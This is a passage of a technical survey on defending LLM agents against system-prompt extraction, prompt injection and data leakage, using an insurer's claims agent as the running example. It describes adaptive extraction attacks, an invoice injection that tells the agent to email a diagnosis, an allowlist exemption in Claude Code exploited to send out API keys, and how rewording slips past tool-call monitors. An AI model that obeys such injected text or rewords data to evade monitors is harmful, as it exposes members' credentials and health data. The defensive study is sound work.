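PromptObfuscation and SysVec replace the readable system prompt with trained vectors. This leaves no text to copy, but the model follows the developer's instructions less faithfully. AREA leaked slightly more than either but kept the application much more usable. Its two usability scores average 7.00, against 5.25 for PromptObfuscation. This difference is the source of the reported gain of over 33%, which was the smallest gain in any of the comparisons. Compared with a plain secrecy instruction, AREA made the application slightly less usable.

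Training AREA's soft prompt takes about nine minutes on one high-end processor and has to be repeated for each new system prompt. It also requires access to the model's internals, so AREA suits a platform that runs its own models. An insurer that rents a closed model could not add it itself.

AREA held up well against several attacks designed to defeat it. It did worse when the researchers let an attacker revise its questions 90 times and picked the best attempt by comparing the replies with the real system prompt. The replies' similarity in meaning to the prompt then rose to about 0.67, mostly through paraphrase. This is close to a worst case, because a real attacker could not make that comparison. AREA also protects only the system prompt, so it would not stop an agent from including a diagnosis in a tool call.

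### Filters on questions and replies

A detector can check a reply before the user sees it. PromptKeeper uses a statistical test to judge whether the model drew on its hidden instructions in a reply, and replaces suspicious replies with ones generated from a dummy prompt. This method works only if ordinary replies are statistically similar. Yang and colleagues found that replies to open-ended requests vary too much to meet this condition, so PromptKeeper flags harmless answers. On Llama 2, leakage was 2.58 with PromptKeeper, compared with 4.73 with a secrecy instruction alone, but the quality of ordinary answers was also lower, at 3.99 compared with 7.29.

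A simpler filter compares each reply with the text it is supposed to protect. Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, tested such a filter and several other defences against an AI attacker that learned from its failures. They put three made-up credentials in the system prompt of Gemini 2.5 Pro and turned off the model's built-in safety filters. The attacker sent ten messages per round, for up to 500 rounds:

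| Defence | Round in which nearly everything leaked |
|--|--|
| Screening of the user's messages | 39 |
| Instructions never to reveal credentials | 49 |
| Markers around the user's text | 84 |
| A written ranking of system over user instructions | 247 |
| Security rules at both the start and end of the prompt | 277 |
| Filter on replies | Never |

Short tests would have missed most of this leakage. After 25 rounds, no defence in the table had failed completely, and the one with rules at both ends had leaked in only 0.4% of cases.

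Deep and colleagues ran the filter three times alone and three times combined with the other defences, and found no leaks. They give the total as 15,000 attacks, although six runs of 5,000 would make 30,000. The filter blocked replies that contained text from the system prompt, and the scoring program also looked for such text, so both would have missed an encoded or reworded credential. The researchers report no false-alarm rate. Most of them work for Swept AI, a company that sells security testing.

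Another of their results favours defences inside the model more than their conclusion suggests. Each defence failed on its own, but when they removed only the output filter and kept the rest, 23 of 5,000 attacks leaked something, and even the largest leak was too small to contain a single credential.

An exact-match filter for the insurer's API key takes little compute and should almost never block a harmless reply, since a long random string won't appear in one by chance. Applying the same filter to the whole system prompt could block a reply that correctly quotes one of the insurer's rules.

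Other detectors examine messages before they reach the model. In *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks*, Nayan, Ji and colleagues (2026) built AdvGuard to catch attackers who spread an attempt to extract the system prompt over several harmless-looking messages. A classifier first checks each message alone. AdvGuard then links the message to the most similar earlier one in the session if the two are similar enough. A neural network judges whether the pattern of links looks like an extraction attempt or an ordinary conversation.

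AdvGuard caught 91.14% to 100% of attack messages, wrongly flagged at most 3.4% of harmless ones, and added about 33 milliseconds per message. With AdvGuard in front of the models, at most 1% of attacks by two adaptive programs recovered the exact system prompt.

Even a false-alarm rate of 3.4% could be a nuisance. If one message in 1,000 to the insurer's agent is an extraction attempt, AdvGuard would block about 34 harmless messages for each attack it caught. It also doesn't cover text that arrives through documents or tools, so it would miss an injection in the clinic's invoice. An injection detector can't simply be used to spot prompt extraction either. Yang and colleagues tried one called DataSentinel on their extraction requests, and it detected only 38.3%.

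### Keeping credentials away from the model

The insurer can protect its API key without relying on a filter by keeping the key out of the model's context. The model can request a claim by its number, and the software that runs the tool can add the key, query the database and return only the claim. No injection can then make the model repeat the key. Deep and colleagues recommend this design.

This works only if the insurer builds the tool carefully. Debugging output can carry the key back into the context, as it did in many of the agent skills described earlier. An agent that can open files may also find the key on disk. Entire, for example, withholds settings that look like credentials from the add-on programs it runs, but warns that those programs can still read the same credentials from the user's home folder.

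Hiding the key also doesn't stop an attacker from using it through the agent. If the lookup tool accepts any claim number, an injection could make the agent fetch another member's claim. The tool should take the member's identity from the login, not from the model, and return only that member's claims.

### Checking what goes into each tool call

The diagnosis needs a different approach, because the agent has to read it. Dong and colleagues built a monitor that checks each tool call after the model has written it and before the software runs it. It applies the violation condition described earlier, using four facts:

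- the source of each protected item, recorded when the item entered the context
- the purpose, taken from the current task
- the destination, fixed when the developer registered the tool
- the field in which the item appears

None of these comes from the model or a document it has read, so an invoice that describes a diagnosis as mandatory can't change the decision. The monitor would also block the survey note that mentions the member's spinal injury.

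The monitor can also ask a person to approve a call. The approval applies only to the exact call the person saw, and any later change cancels it. Developers can also register permitted conversions. For instance, if the software turns an income into a product tier, the monitor treats the tier as derived from the income and can allow it for a loan but block it for marketing.

Dong and colleagues tested the monitor on calls based on 12 of their made-up sessions. It blocked all 12 calls that copied the customer's profile. In a second check, it blocked all nine prohibited calls and allowed all three authorized ones. The monitor follows fixed rules, and the researchers had given it complete information about the source of every item, so these results mainly confirm that the program works as designed. The tests didn't measure how well it would perform in a working agent or how often it would block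 something useful.

The monitor's main gap is rewording. It detects exact values, planted markers and registered conversions, so "trouble with her back" could get past a rule about "spinal injury". Information-flow control, an older technique that labels data and tracks the labels through a program, would in principle also cover paraphrases. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* explains that this is hard with a language model because the model mixes all its inputs, so the software can't tell which of them influenced a given sentence. If the software treated every sentence as possibly dependent on the diagnosis, the insurer's agent could hardly send anything.

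Bhattarai and Vu propose a similar check on actions. The model picks from a fixed list of actions and fills in the details, and a separate program applies a rule

σ(action, details, context) → allow or deny

The paper proves that if this program works correctly and every action passes through it, nothing the model writes can cause a denied action. The proof is short because the conclusion is nearly contained in the assumptions. Writing σ is the difficult part, and the theorem wouldn't protect an insurer that forgot to prohibit diagnoses in survey notes. The paper also states that the gate can't prevent harm through actions the policy allows.

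### Limiting where data can go

Restricting where an agent can send data can stop a leak without analysing the data itself. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* analyses eleven real attacks on agents, including data theft from Microsoft Copilot and ChatGPT, and classifies all eleven as failures to control the flow of information. A list of permitted sites blocked every attempt in the *Silent Egress* tests, and Anthropic fixed the vulnerability behind the Memory Heist by restricting which links Claude could follow.

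Such lists can still allow disclosure if one of their entries is unsafe. Claude Code required approval for many commands that could contact unknown servers, but its developers had exempted one, presumably because they thought it was harmless, and this let an injection send out a programmer's API keys.

The insurer could limit its email tool to the member's registered address and the clinics it works with. This would block messages to unknown addresses, but not messages to the clinic if an attacker had taken over its account. The survey company is also a permitted recipient, and the agent can overshare with it even when nobody is attacking. In both cases, the insurer needs to check each message's content as well as its destination.

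### Storing less, for less time

Removing secrets before the software writes a record is better than cleaning up later, when there may already be dozens of copies. Entire makes this redaction hard to skip. Its code for saving transcripts accepts only text that has passed through the redaction step, so a developer who forgets that step gets an error when building the program. If a team turns on the optional AI filter for personal data and the filter fails, Entire cancels the upload.

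Redaction always involves a trade-off between missing secrets and damaging records. Entire skips file paths, image data and fields whose names end in "id" because matches there are usually false alarms, so it doesn't redact secrets in those places. The insurer could add its own rule for the format of its membership numbers. A diagnosis written in ordinary words has no fixed format, so the insurer would need a filter that analyses the meaning of text, and such filters make mistakes.

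Short retention limits the damage from whatever redaction misses. If the insurer's agent has r conversations a day and the software deletes each one after T days, the store holds about

N = r × T

conversations. At 500 a day, this comes to 15,000 with a 30-day limit and more than 900,000 with a five-year one. The limit has to be long enough for tasks that wait on a person, such as a payment that needs approval. It also has to cover checkpoints, logs and backups, or the insurer will delete the transcript and keep its contents.

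Separation by user determines whether one leak exposes one member or all of them. Bhattarai and Vu give the example of a research group's agent that learns one scientist's methods, saves them in shared notes and later reveals unpublished work to a colleague. Their solution is to label everything the agent saves and retrieves, and to allow a transfer only if

label(source) ⊑ label(destination)

The symbol ⊑ means the policy permits data with the first label to go to a place with the second. If each member of the insurance plan has a separate label, nothing from one member's sessions can enter another's. But the agent then can't apply what it learned from one claim to the next unless somebody removes the personal details first.

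Labels for each member don't protect a member from an injection in her own session, since the agent is allowed to read everything that carries her label. The agent should therefore have no access to old sessions by default. The insurer could give it only the current claim and let the member choose whether to bring in an earlier conversation. The member would sometimes have to repeat herself, but an injection in a dentist's invoice could no longer reach what she wrote about her depression.

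### What encryption cannot stop

Encryption makes stored data unreadable without the key. It protects the insurer if a thief copies the checkpoint database or steals a backup, as long as the key is stored elsewhere.

Encrypting stored conversations does not help when the attacker goes through software that already has the key. To continue a conversation, the insurer's application has to decrypt the member's history and put it in the context window as ordinary text, where an injection can act on it. The same is true of a search tool that decrypts old sessions for the agent. A flaw like the one in LangGraph's SQLite checkpointer could have a similar effect, because an application tricked into fetching other people's conversations may decrypt them too.

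Model providers also need readable text. Encryption in transit protects a request from eavesdroppers on the network, but the provider has to decrypt the request before the model can process it. The intruders in Moore's test took requests from inside the providers' systems.

Separate keys for each member would reduce the damage, as long as the application can unlock a member's key only while that member is logged in. A break-in would then expose the members active at the time instead of everyone. If one server can use every key at any time, the insurer loses most of this benefit. Deleting a member's key would also make every encrypted copy of that member's history unreadable, including those in forgotten backups.

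### After a leak

The insurer should first cancel every exposed credential, which is much quicker than finding every copy. A single missed credential can let the attacker back in, as in the Trivy case.

Next, the insurer has to close the route that the data took and look for remaining copies. For a single diagnosis, these could be in:

- the session transcript, and every checkpoint saved after the diagnosis entered the conversation
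- the agent's memory and any case notes it wrote
- application logs and backups
- records held by the model provider and by companies whose tools the agent called

Deleting or editing the visible record often leaves the original data in storage, as with LangGraph's old checkpoints. When Entire's AI filter removes personal data before an upload, the unfiltered version stays on the programmer's computer until Git, the version-control program, deletes it.

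Finally, the insurer has to tell the people affected what leaked and who may have it. A member can't replace a leaked diagnosis, but she can watch for fraud or blackmail that uses it. The insurer needs evidence to write this notice, and if it keeps transcripts only briefly, it may be unable to work out whose data leaked.

The monitor built by Dong and colleagues separately records what the model wrote, what the monitor allowed, what the software ran and what the recipient received, so investigators can tell a blocked attempt from a real leak. Keeping full copies of all four would create another store of private data. As a compromise, the insurer could keep the time, tool, destination and type of data for a long period and delete the contents early.

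### What each layer would have stopped at the insurer

Four incidents illustrate how an agent's data can be disclosed. In the first, a member persuades the agent to reveal the API key. In the second, an injection in an invoice tells the agent to email the diagnosis to a stranger. In the third, the agent mentions the diagnosis in a customer survey, though no attacker is involved. In the fourth, a thief copies the checkpoint database.

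| Defence | Member asks for the key | Invoice makes the agent email the diagnosis | Agent overshares in a survey | Thief copies the database |
|--|--|--|--|--|
| Training and written instructions | Less likely | Less likely | Less likely | No effect |
| Exact-match filter on replies | Stops exact copies | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Key held by the tool software | Stops it | No effect | No effect | Keeps the key out of saved conversations |
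| Monitor on tool calls | No effect | Stops exact copies | Stops exact copies | No effect |
| List of permitted recipients | No effect | Stops it | No effect | No effect |
| Redaction before saving | No effect | No effect | No effect | Removes most keys, may miss the diagnosis |
| Deletion after 30 days | No effect | No effect | No effect | Exposes only recent sessions |
| Encryption | No effect | No effect | No effect | Stops it if the thief lacks the decryption key |

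Moving the API key into the tool software is the best first step. It takes little work, stops the member's attack completely and keeps the key out of every transcript and checkpoint saved from then on. The list of email recipients is nearly as simple.

The diagnosis will remain harder to protect, because the agent needs it and can describe it in many ways. Staff pay claims below a certain sum without review, and the agent doesn't need to know that sum to explain how to dispute a claim. A filter could miss the sum if the agent wrote it in words, but the insurer can take it out of the document that the agent searches and keep it where only staff can see it.
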